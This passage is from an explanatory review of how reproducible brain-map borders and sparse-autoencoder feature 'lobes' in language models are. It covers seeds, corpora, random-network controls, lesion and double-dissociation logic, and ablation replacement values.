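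They split the sessions in half, drew a map from each half, and compared the maps with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. The two maps scored 0.87. A map from a single nine-minute session scored only about 0.27 against one from 42 sessions. Studies at the time commonly scanned each person at rest for five to ten minutes, so some of the disagreement between individual maps in the literature is probably noise.

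To test whether the borders were in meaningful places, Laumann and colleagues moved the whole map to 1,000 random positions on the cortical surface. This preserves the sizes and shapes of the parcels, so it controls for the advantage of small ones. The parcels were more uniform in the true position than in any random one, by 23 standard deviations. In this person, the parcels of a group-average map were more uniform than those of its shifted copies by only 2.1 standard deviations, and the parcels of a popular anatomical atlas were slightly less uniform than those of its shifted copies.

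The map also fitted data that were not used to make it. The same person did a range of tasks, which gave 27 comparisons between conditions. In 22 of them, significantly more of the activity fell inside the map's parcels than inside those of the shifted maps. Laumann and colleagues also located the early visual areas independently by showing the person a rotating checkerboard. The parcel edges followed the border of the primary visual cortex in both hemispheres, but they missed part of the border between the next two visual areas and divided some areas that were undivided in the checkerboard results.

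The border of the primary visual cortex is probably the clearest example of one that doesn't depend on the method, because it falls in about the same position whether researchers locate it by cells, myelin or responses to images. Constable accepts this but says that borders outside the primary sensory and motor areas are unclear.

Researchers have found some agreement across the rest of the cortex too. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* notes that three research groups, working from cells, myelin and brain scans, each divided the neocortex into about 180 areas. But two maps can each have 180 areas without sharing a border. The overlapping changes that Glasser and colleagues used are stronger evidence of shared boundaries, because a quirk of one measure is unlikely to produce a matching change in another.

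Laumann and colleagues drew their parcels only from scans at rest, so their result is compatible with Salehi's. A brain could have one reproducible map at rest and a somewhat different but equally reproducible map during a memory task. The broad layout seems to change less than the details. Kieliba, Madugula and colleagues (2019) scanned people during continuous tasks and found that networks spanning the whole brain stayed much the same from task to task (*Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands*).

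### Individual maps and group maps

A brain region can have definite borders in every person and still be hard to find on an average map, because its exact location varies between people. *Fast reproducible identification and large-scale databasing of individual functional cognitive networks* superimposed the activity of many people doing the same tasks. Few voxels were active in more than a third of them, and even in the left motor cortex no voxel was active in more than about 66%. Searching each person's data for a peak of activity near the expected location found one in the left motor cortex of 90% of people.

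For this reason, many experimenters use a localizer to find regions in each volunteer. To find an area that responds to faces, for example, they show faces and other objects and select the voxels that respond more to the faces. *What is the relationship between functionally localized brain regions* (Rahabi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026), which Glasser coauthored, compared this approach with the map by Glasser and colleagues for four regions, which respond selectively to faces, places, bodies and written words. All four regions were strongly selective in separate data when chosen with localizers. In the nearest standard areas, selectivity was much weaker for places and bodies and reversed for faces and words.

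A researcher who used the standard area in place of the face region could therefore conclude that people have no such region. This doesn't prove that the standard borders are wrong, since Glasser and colleagues looked for places where several properties change together, while a localizer identifies one kind of response. The mismatch also extends beyond these four regions. *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* found a median overlap of only 11% between the standard area and the one identified by a localizer for one visual area that responds to motion, and 43% for a neighbouring pair of motion areas.

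Standard atlases are still useful because they reduce hundreds of thousands of voxels to a few hundred numbers and let researchers compare results. Constable, although a critic of fixed maps, writes that models predicting people's behaviour from brain connections generally work about as well with any atlas of 200 to 400 parcels. Since these atlases have different borders, their similar performance is a reason not to treat good predictions as evidence for any one atlas's borders.

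Conclusions about the connections depend more on how the parcels are drawn. *Within node connectivity changes, not simply edge changes, influence graph theory measures* (Luo, Greene and Constable, 2021) compared statistics of brain networks between tasks and between men and women. Some differences disappeared when the parcels could change shape, and others appeared only then.

### Selecting and testing with the same data

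A localizer can pick out voxels that look selective only by chance, so it matters that Rahabi and colleagues measured selectivity in separate data. Suppose a scanner records 1,024 voxels, none of them related to faces. The experimenter shows a face and a house ten times each, in pairs, and notes which picture gets the larger response in each voxel. Since the responses are noise, either picture is equally likely to get the larger response each time, and on average one voxel will favor the face in all ten pairs.

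By chance, about 45 voxels will respond more strongly to the face in eight of the ten pairs, 10 will do so in nine, and one will do so in all ten. If the experimenter selects these 56 voxels as the "face region" and then tests the region on the same recordings, the response to the face will be stronger in 82% of the comparisons. If the experimenter shows ten new pairs instead, it will be stronger in about 50%.

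Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this mistake "double dipping" and show that it can occur despite precautions that look sensible. They scanned people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that distinguished any two of the conditions, and then divided the scans into training and test sets for a classifier. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment with more than 90% accuracy.

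Kriegeskorte and colleagues then put random numbers through the same procedure and got equivalent results, because the test scans had influenced the choice of voxels and so were not independent. When they corrected this, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. With the real scans, accuracy for the judgment also fell to chance, so the flawed analysis had produced that effect. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

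The mistake can also distort the results for a region that really is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a patch of brain that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the patch by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. This made them more likely to include voxels at the edge of the patch if noise had raised those voxels' response to A. In 20 of 100 simulations, the patch seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B, whereas a valid test would produce about five such errors.

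Of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that these claims were false.

Testing on new recordings removes the advantage a region gets from chance noise, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of pictures. If only the faces were in colour, a region that responds to colour would seem selective for faces in the new recordings too.

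## Would another dictionary, corpus or number of clusters give the same lobes?

Laumann and colleagues tested their brain map by drawing it twice, from separate halves of the scans. Researchers could test the lobes similarly, by repeating the study with other settings and checking whether the code and math lobe reappears. At least eight settings could matter: the autoencoder's random seed, the size of its dictionary, the layer, the firing threshold, the length of the text window, the affinity score, the number of clusters and the corpus. Published evidence exists for several of these, but nearly all of it concerns single features.

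### Another random seed

Autoencoder training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. If a model has one true set of features, autoencoders with different seeds should find the same ones, perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training two autoencoders on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, so only the seed differed.

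The Hungarian algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoders' directions and once using the decoders'. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a pair of autoencoders on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

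Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature fires. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder fires on single characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the criterion ignores the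 encoder, which makes it looser.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the autoencoder's output, then putting the altered output back into GPT-2, harmed the model's predictions much more than doing the same with unstable features. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for unstable features firing less often. The unstable features mostly fired on superficial details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

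As a group, however, the unstable features were reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. This is possible because different sets of directions can describe the same space. For example, one person might describe positions on a flat field by how far they lie to the north and east, and another by how far they lie to the north-east and south-east. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows one way instability can arise, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

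*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result when it advises researchers to look for the level of description that stays the same across seeds. Lobes could be such a level. If a second run learns different LaTeX features that fire in the same documents, the lobe might hardly change. Neither of the two seed studies clustered its features into lobes, so this is a guess.

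Testing whether a different random seed would give the same lobes would require new autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the collection that Li and colleagues used, started from the same seed. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design, in which each feature learns its own firing threshold, is somewhat reassuring, because only 3 to 5% of JumpReLU features on GPT-2 were unstable. Longer training also helps, but in the main GPT-2 experiment the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

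*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of web text with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the model and layer in which the lobes were found. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. But for one common design, only 2% of its features matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

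Ghosh and colleagues also describe a loosely matched pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The feature from the small autoencoder fires on medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner fires on mathematical expressions, code and lists. Anyone who compared two lobe maps through such pairs would treat a medical feature and a math feature as the same.

### Concepts without natural borders

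Different seeds might also give different features because some concepts have no natural units. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, temperatures and years along smooth curves or surfaces. An autoencoder covers each curve with many overlapping features, each responding to one stretch. Among the features for years, some respond to years with the same last digit, and others to years in the same decade.

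A second autoencoder could divide the same curve in different places and describe it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the instability between seeds. In their view, the model's real unit is the whole curve, and researchers find different features because they are comparing pieces of it.

Lobes could have the same problem on a larger scale. Mathematics overlaps with code in a script for numerical analysis, and with ordinary prose in a physics paper. Spectral clustering has to put each feature in exactly one lobe, so it splits the overlapping features where the links between them are weakest. Features near the border could move to another lobe when the seed or the sample of text changes, even if the middle of each lobe is stable.

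### A larger dictionary or a different layer

In a larger dictionary, several specific features often replace one general feature, which is called feature splitting. In a related effect, called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words that start with the letter L, which may not activate on "lion" because another feature already represents that word. Li and colleagues mention splitting as a reason to wonder whether there is any right scale at which to study features.

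Splitting features also changes the phi values used for clustering. The two coin-tossing features, which fire at random in half of all mathematical blocks, have a phi of 0.44 when a fifth of the corpus is mathematical. Suppose a larger dictionary splits each into ten features that each fire at random in 5% of the mathematical blocks. Phi between two such features from different originals is then 0.04, even though both still fire only on mathematics. Spectral clustering could still find the lobe, since it depends on the relative strength of links. But if math features split more finely than dialogue features, the math lobe would become less cohesive for reasons unrelated to how the model does mathematics. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds.

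The published lobes all come from layer 12. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions were less likely to fire together at layer 0 than at layer 12, so the match between lobes and geometry may be weaker in early layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally become more stable in deeper layers, which is another reason not to assume that a map from one layer holds for the rest.

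### The threshold and the window

A feature might have a coefficient of about 0.5 on ordinary English and 5 on equations. With a firing threshold of 0.1, it would fire in nearly every block and have little connection to any topic, but with the threshold of 1 that Li and colleagues used, it would look like a pure math feature. Researchers could find out how many of Gemma's features are like this by repeating the clustering at several thresholds.

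The length of the window probably matters more. An average of 41 of the roughly 16,000 features are active at each token, so an average feature is active at 0.25% of tokens. If its activity were scattered at random, the share of windows in which it fires would depend on their length as follows:

| Length of window | Share of windows in which the feature fires |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.25% |
| 256 tokens | 47% |
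| 1,024 tokens | 92% |

Real features are concentrated in certain documents, and the threshold of 1 excludes some weak activity, so the true shares are lower, but the trend is the same. With very long windows, common features co-occur with nearly everything, and with very short ones, features on the same subject may never co-occur. For example, features for "Tuesday" and "Friday" would hardly ever fire on the same token but would often fire in the same 256-token block of a timetable, so only the longer window would group them. The phrase-level clusters that Clarke and colleagues found with a one-token window fit this pattern.

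### The affinity score and the number of clusters

None of the five scores that Li and colleagues tried accounts for third features, so none can show whether two features fire together because of each other or because of a common topic.

Bhalla and colleagues used a score that partly can. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination of active and inactive features a probability

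p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly features i and j tend to fire together once the state of every other feature is known. Suppose that some third feature fires in all the mathematical blocks and nowhere else. The coupling between the two coin-tossing features would then be zero, because the third feature already accounts for everything they have in common. In practice no feature marks a topic so perfectly, and some of the topic's influence would remain in the couplings.

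Bhalla and colleagues tested five scores on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three groups best, while the cosine similarity of the features' directions failed to separate them. The test was small, but this failure is relevant here because Li and colleagues preferred phi for producing the lobes that agreed best with feature directions.

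The code and math lobe survived the change from two lobes to three, which is encouraging, but two and three are very small numbers of clusters for 16,000 features. With ten or fifty clusters, code might separate from mathematics, and then perhaps Python from HTML and algebra from geometry. Some of these finer groups might be just as reproducible. "The math lobe" would then be a group at one level in a hierarchy of topics, and the number of clusters the researcher chose would determine which level appears on the map.

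### Another corpus

The choice of corpus can affect the lobes at two stages, because researchers train the autoencoder on one body of text and count which features fire together in another.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two true features always occur together in the training data, an autoencoder that learns only from reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. The sparsity penalty favours merging them. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together with coefficients of 1. Representing them separately requires coefficients that sum to 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing midway between them needs a coefficient of only √2, or about 1.41, and rebuilds the activation just as well. A corpus in which equations appear only in LaTeX could therefore yield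 features that combine the mathematics with its markup.

Even the choice of examples from a single corpus affects the features an autoencoder learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples contained unusually large activations, 29% larger on average in the smallest sample for Gemma. Autoencoders trained on the varied samples had features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

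Statistics based on counts depend on the mix of topics in the corpus. For example, the phi coefficient of 0.44 between the coin-tossing features would fall to 0.17 if mathematics made up 80% of the corpus.

### Would an untrained network have lobes?

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found voxels whose signal was significantly related to the task. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of voxels tested, and without that correction some voxels will appear significant by chance.

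*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. For a language model, the obvious system of this kind is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they kept the trained embeddings. For each autoencoder, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features and use the descriptions to judge which tokens activate them. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the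 trained and randomized versions. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, and the scores were close to chance.

An untrained network can have describable features because it preserves a lot of information about its input. If an embedding is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the coefficients in z, which determine the features present. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make activations sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

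The paper concludes that a good description score doesn't by itself show that training produced the feature. It does not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one token or a few. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models.

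Reproducibility distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than good descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had good descriptions, but a much smaller share reappeared across seeds. So if a single feature reappears across seeds, that is some evidence that the network has learned something.

Recurrence across seeds would be weaker evidence for a lobe than for a single feature. Features that respond to a backslash, a curly bracket or the word "theta" will fire in the same documents even in a random network, because those tokens occur in the same documents. An untrained Gemma might well have a code and math lobe, and the lobe might return with every seed even if few of its features did. An even simpler control would leave out the network, treat each vocabulary token as a feature, and cluster the tokens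 by which blocks they appear in.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values while the rest is trained. When the output of these autoencoders replaced a model's activations, the model's predictions were only modestly worse than with fully trained autoencoders. When the decoder could move slightly from its random starting point, the results were about as good as with full training. In a test of how well five features together could identify a concept, the frozen versions scored only 3 to 8% lower than fully trained ones.

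Training an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder would be a stricter control for the lobes' geometry than the one Li and colleagues used. They replaced the features' directions with random ones after the clustering, which was bound to destroy any relation between the clusters and the directions. With a frozen random decoder, the encoder would learn when to use each direction, so features that fire together might still point in similar directions. If they did, the match between lobes and geometry would be weak evidence about the directions the model uses.

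One objection to all these controls is that a random network also performs a simple kind of computation, as Heap and colleagues concede, and an autoencoder might describe it correctly. The comparison is still useful because it separates what training added from what was already in the text, and it doesn't reject every result. Méloux and colleagues show this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a model's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places did significantly better in the final layers of the trained model than in the random versions, although much of the information was already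 in the embeddings.

Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That exemption arguably covers the original lobe study, but it would not cover a later claim that Gemma has a part for mathematics.

### How to test a lobe map

A robustness test would repeat the whole analysis several times, changing one setting at a time. The resulting maps are hard to compare because autoencoders trained with different seeds don't learn the same features. Pairing the features and ignoring those without a close match could discard more than half of them. A better method would be to run the same new documents through every version and record what share of each lobe's features fire in each block of text. Lobes from different runs correspond if their shares rise and fall together, and the Hungarian algorithm can pair lobes in the same way it pairs features.

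Where features can be paired, researchers should score the agreement between two maps against chance. If one lobe holds 90% of the features in both maps, random labels will agree for 82% of features. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this chance agreement. For two lobes of equal size, a score of 0.28 means that 80% of features are in matching lobes, and 0.71 means that 95% are.

The most informative comparison is with features that share topics but are otherwise independent. Researchers can create them from the real data by shuffling each feature's firings separately among blocks from the same source. A feature that fired in 100 of the 200 mathematical blocks still fires in 100 of them, chosen at random. This preserves how often each feature fires in each source and removes any other relation between features.

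The two features that each fire in 100 blocks, and together in 60, have a phi of 0.56. If all their firings were in the 200 mathematical blocks and were shuffled among those blocks, the features would fire together in about 50 blocks on average, and in 60 or more less than once in 200 shuffles. The pair would therefore have something in common beyond the topic, though its phi within the mathematical blocks would be only 0.20. But with more than 130 million pairs, several hundred thousand could pass such a test by chance, as the salmon's voxels did, so the test should apply to the map as a whole.

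To do that, researchers would cluster each shuffled dataset in exactly the same way as the real one and compare how compact the lobes are, for example by the average phi within lobes minus the average phi between them. Méloux and colleagues give the formula for the result. If k of B shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Shuffling keeps the features' identities, so researchers can also check whether each feature lands in the same lobe as before. If 95% of them do, the topics alone are enough to produce the map, even if the real lobes are slightly more compact.

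The sources in the Pile are broad, so a narrower topic such as geometry could still make the real lobes stand out from shuffled ones. A stricter test would shuffle each feature's firings only among the blocks of a single document, which has at most four. That would preserve the document's subject, but it would also hide any real division of labour that lasts for a whole document. A lobe that fails this test could still do the model's mathematics, but its co-firing would not be evidence of that.

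The published lobes have passed some of these checks:

| Check | Result for the published lobes |
|---|---|
| Other affinity scores | The code and math lobe appeared with all five |
| Other numbers of clusters | It appeared with two and with three |
| Shuffled labels and random directions | The match between lobes and geometry far exceeded chance |
| Another seed, dictionary size or layer | No result reported |
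| Another threshold, window or corpus | No result reported |
| An untrained network | No result reported |
| Features that share only topics | No result reported |

Li and colleagues have published their code, so changing the threshold, window or corpus, or running the shuffling test, would take little more than computing time. Testing other seeds or an untrained Gemma would require training new autoencoders.

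## Why does disabling a part not by itself show what the part does?

A lobe might reappear with every seed, corpus and threshold yet contribute nothing to the model's ability to do mathematics, so researchers would still have to disable it and retest the model. Neurologists have inferred the functions of brain regions from damage since the nineteenth century, and most of the mistakes they learned to avoid are also possible with a language model.

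### Single and double dissociations

Suppose disabling the math lobe lowers a model's score on a mathematics test from 80% to 50% but leaves its score on a reading test at 90%. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It could mean that the lobe does mathematics, or that the mathematics test is harder and any damage of this size would have lowered the score.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes Karl Lashley's finding that rats struggled with a complex maze once they had lost more than 15% of their cortex, whichever part it was. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of it. A 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore impair performance on the complex maze but not the simpler one, even though no region specializes in complex mazes.

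In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described better evidence, which he called a double dissociation. One patient fails task 1 but does task 2 normally, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't easily explain both results, because if task 1 were harder, the patient who fails task 2 should have struggled with task 1 too.

Two patients with memory problems show how useful this can be. After surgery on the temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. That fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. But KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. This contradicted the theory, and psychologists began to favour models with another route into long-term memory.

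### One damaged system can look like two

Tim Shallice pointed out that opposite dissociations can also come from a single system, if two tasks depend on it in different ways. Imagine that task 1 holds up well under light damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with light damage | 95% | 60% |
| Patient with heavy damage | 5% | 20% |

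One patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the other does the reverse, but the lightly damaged patient outperforms the heavily damaged one on both. Davies explains that the evidence for separate systems is much better if each patient also outperforms the other on one of the tasks. For two lobes, disabling the math lobe should harm mathematics not only more than it harms dialogue, but also more than disabling the dialogue lobe harms mathematics. Likewise, disabling the dialogue lobe should harm dialogue more than it harms mathematics, and more than disabling the math lobe harms dialogue.

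A double dissociation can still have other explanations. Both tasks might need the same two modules, with task 1 relying more on one and task 2 more on the other. Or there might be no modules at all. Shallice gives the example of two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field. Each sees what the other misses, but the tissue serving both parts forms one continuous map. If Gemma's features formed a continuum from algebra to small talk, disabling either end separately would also produce a double dissociation.

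Researchers have produced double dissociations in artificial networks whose wiring they know completely. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), discusses a network that Plaut and Shallice trained to read 40 words by way of their meanings. Cutting connections near the letters mostly harmed abstract words, while cutting connections to the units that tidy up a word's meaning mostly harmed concrete words. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. The network represented abstract words with fewer units of meaning, so they relied less on the units that tidy up meaning. Real patients show the same pattern. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% and 67%. Plaut called the network's behaviour a double dissociation without modularity, but Bullinaria thinks the dispute is mostly about whether to call the two damaged sites modules.

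Bullinaria also found that small networks produce false double dissociations. With too few units, one unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total, because other units' contributions partly cancel it. Removing that unit then makes performance on individual items change erratically, sometimes in opposite directions for two kinds of item. These dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing each unit's contribution with the total, or by repeating the lesion with many random sets of units.

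The effect of damage also depends on how often each kind of item appeared in training. In a model of English past tenses, damage seemed to affect irregular verbs less than regular ones, but the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often. Mathematics, code and dialogue also make up very different shares of a language model's training text, so two tests should use material that is similarly common in that text as well as similarly difficult.

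Dissociations are still useful evidence. Chater argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can count heavily against a theory if no model of that type can reproduce it. Davies similarly treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which can favour one explanation over another without proving it.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

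Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on something that engineers already understand. They used a simulation that accurately reproduces each of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

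Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games when removed. Some stopped only *Donkey Kong*, so by the usual logic of lesions they are necessary for *Donkey Kong* and not for the other two games.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and no engineer designed one for a particular game. A game presumably fails because it needs an operation that the other games don't use, or use only in less critical places. Jonas and Kording doubt the pattern would extend to other games.

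A feature that looks specific to mathematics could have the same explanation if researchers test it on only three benchmarks. They can check by adding many unrelated tasks that might need the same operation, such as totalling a bill or working out a date. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. This is hard to arrange in an animal but easy in a language model, where two sets of prompts can differ only in whether the sum requires a carry.

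The comparison weakens claims about lobes less than claims about single features. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, and a lobe of several thousand features is more like a chip than a transistor. They deny only that locating a function amounts to understanding how the system performs it.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

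In animals, the effect of losing a brain region can depend on how recent the loss is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this five to ten days after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers used the drug muscimol to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance collapsed, even though the drug reached a much smaller area than the earlier lesions had. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as ever.

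They found the same disagreement in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which controls the song's timing. Birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds injected with muscimol in Nif sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections just above Nif had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

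Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped at once and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the next few days, and the song was back to normal by the second day, too soon for the birds to have relearned it through practice. The researchers think HVC adjusted to the missing input. They call a region "permissive" for a behaviour if other regions only need its activity to work normally, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, although it may be instructive while a young bird learns one.

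However, the more recent *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's connections to HVC did not measurably change the song in four birds. Light on the same connections did alter HVC's activity in anaesthetized birds. Perhaps the disruption has to be longer or more complete to affect the song.

Disabling part of a language model is more like the drug than the lesion, because the other parts learned to work with that part present and their weights cannot adjust before the test. A fall in the model's mathematics score could therefore mean that the lobe supplies the mathematics, or only that later layers malfunction without their usual input. A researcher could distinguish these by disabling the lobe, training the rest of the model briefly on text without mathematics, and testing it again. If its score recovered without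 practice in mathematics, the lobe's role was probably permissive.

### What replaces the missing activation

Disabling part of a model means replacing that part's output with another value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual choices. To compare them, suppose an attention head contributes 12 in some direction on the text being tested, 10 on average over many texts, and 9 on a particular unrelated text.

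| Method | Replacement | Value here | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | −12 |
| Mean ablation | The average over a set of reference texts | 10 | −2 |
| Resample ablation | The value from another text | 9 | −3 |
| Optimal ablation | Whichever constant harms the model's predictions least | Varies | Varies |

There is no reason to think that setting a part's output to zero is neutral for a model. The head in this example adds about 10 to everything, and later layers may depend on that constant as HVC depends on Nif. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that when performance falls after zero ablation, researchers can't tell whether the part was important or the zero was disruptive. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but the average can also be a value that never occurs. If a unit is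 always +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average may be 0, which corresponds to neither singular nor plural.

Resampling avoids this when it copies a part's whole activation from a real text. Hanna and colleagues use pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which differ in only one way. The result depends on the pair. For example, if both texts are sums that need a carry, swapping the activation that represents the carry may have no effect.

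Sometimes the ablation method makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for mathematics. It reports that zero ablation of these heads lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36%. Both lowered general performance by about 1%. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6%.

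In other cases, the method of disabling a part changes the size of the effect but not its direction. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared disabling neurons tied to language with disabling neurons tied to other domains, in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Replacing the language neurons' activations with those from a contrasting text lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points, while replacing them with averages lowered it by 6.2. With either method, disabling neurons tied to other domains lowered it by less than 1 point.

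The choice of replacement value can also determine whether ablation shows a difference between sets of heads. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 for both sets tested, one associated with reasoning and the other with the original base model. The researchers then used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, and they interpret its effects only as evidence that the model performs worse when the heads are completely off. That limit is reasonable, but a difference that appears with one replacement value and disappears with another is weak evidence about what the heads normally do.

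The simplest control is to repeat the ablation with several replacement values, including at least one from real text, and to ablate random units of similar size and activity in the same way. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) shows why the random units matter. Setting selected units to an average value lowered accuracy on grammar tests by 7.9%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%, almost three quarters as much.

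Disabling a part also can't show that the part is enough for the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore look for circuits, small networks of components that keep the model's behaviour roughly unchanged when everything else is ablated. If a lobe passed this test for addition, that would be much stronger evidence that it does addition than a lower score when it is disabled.

### A few units with extreme values

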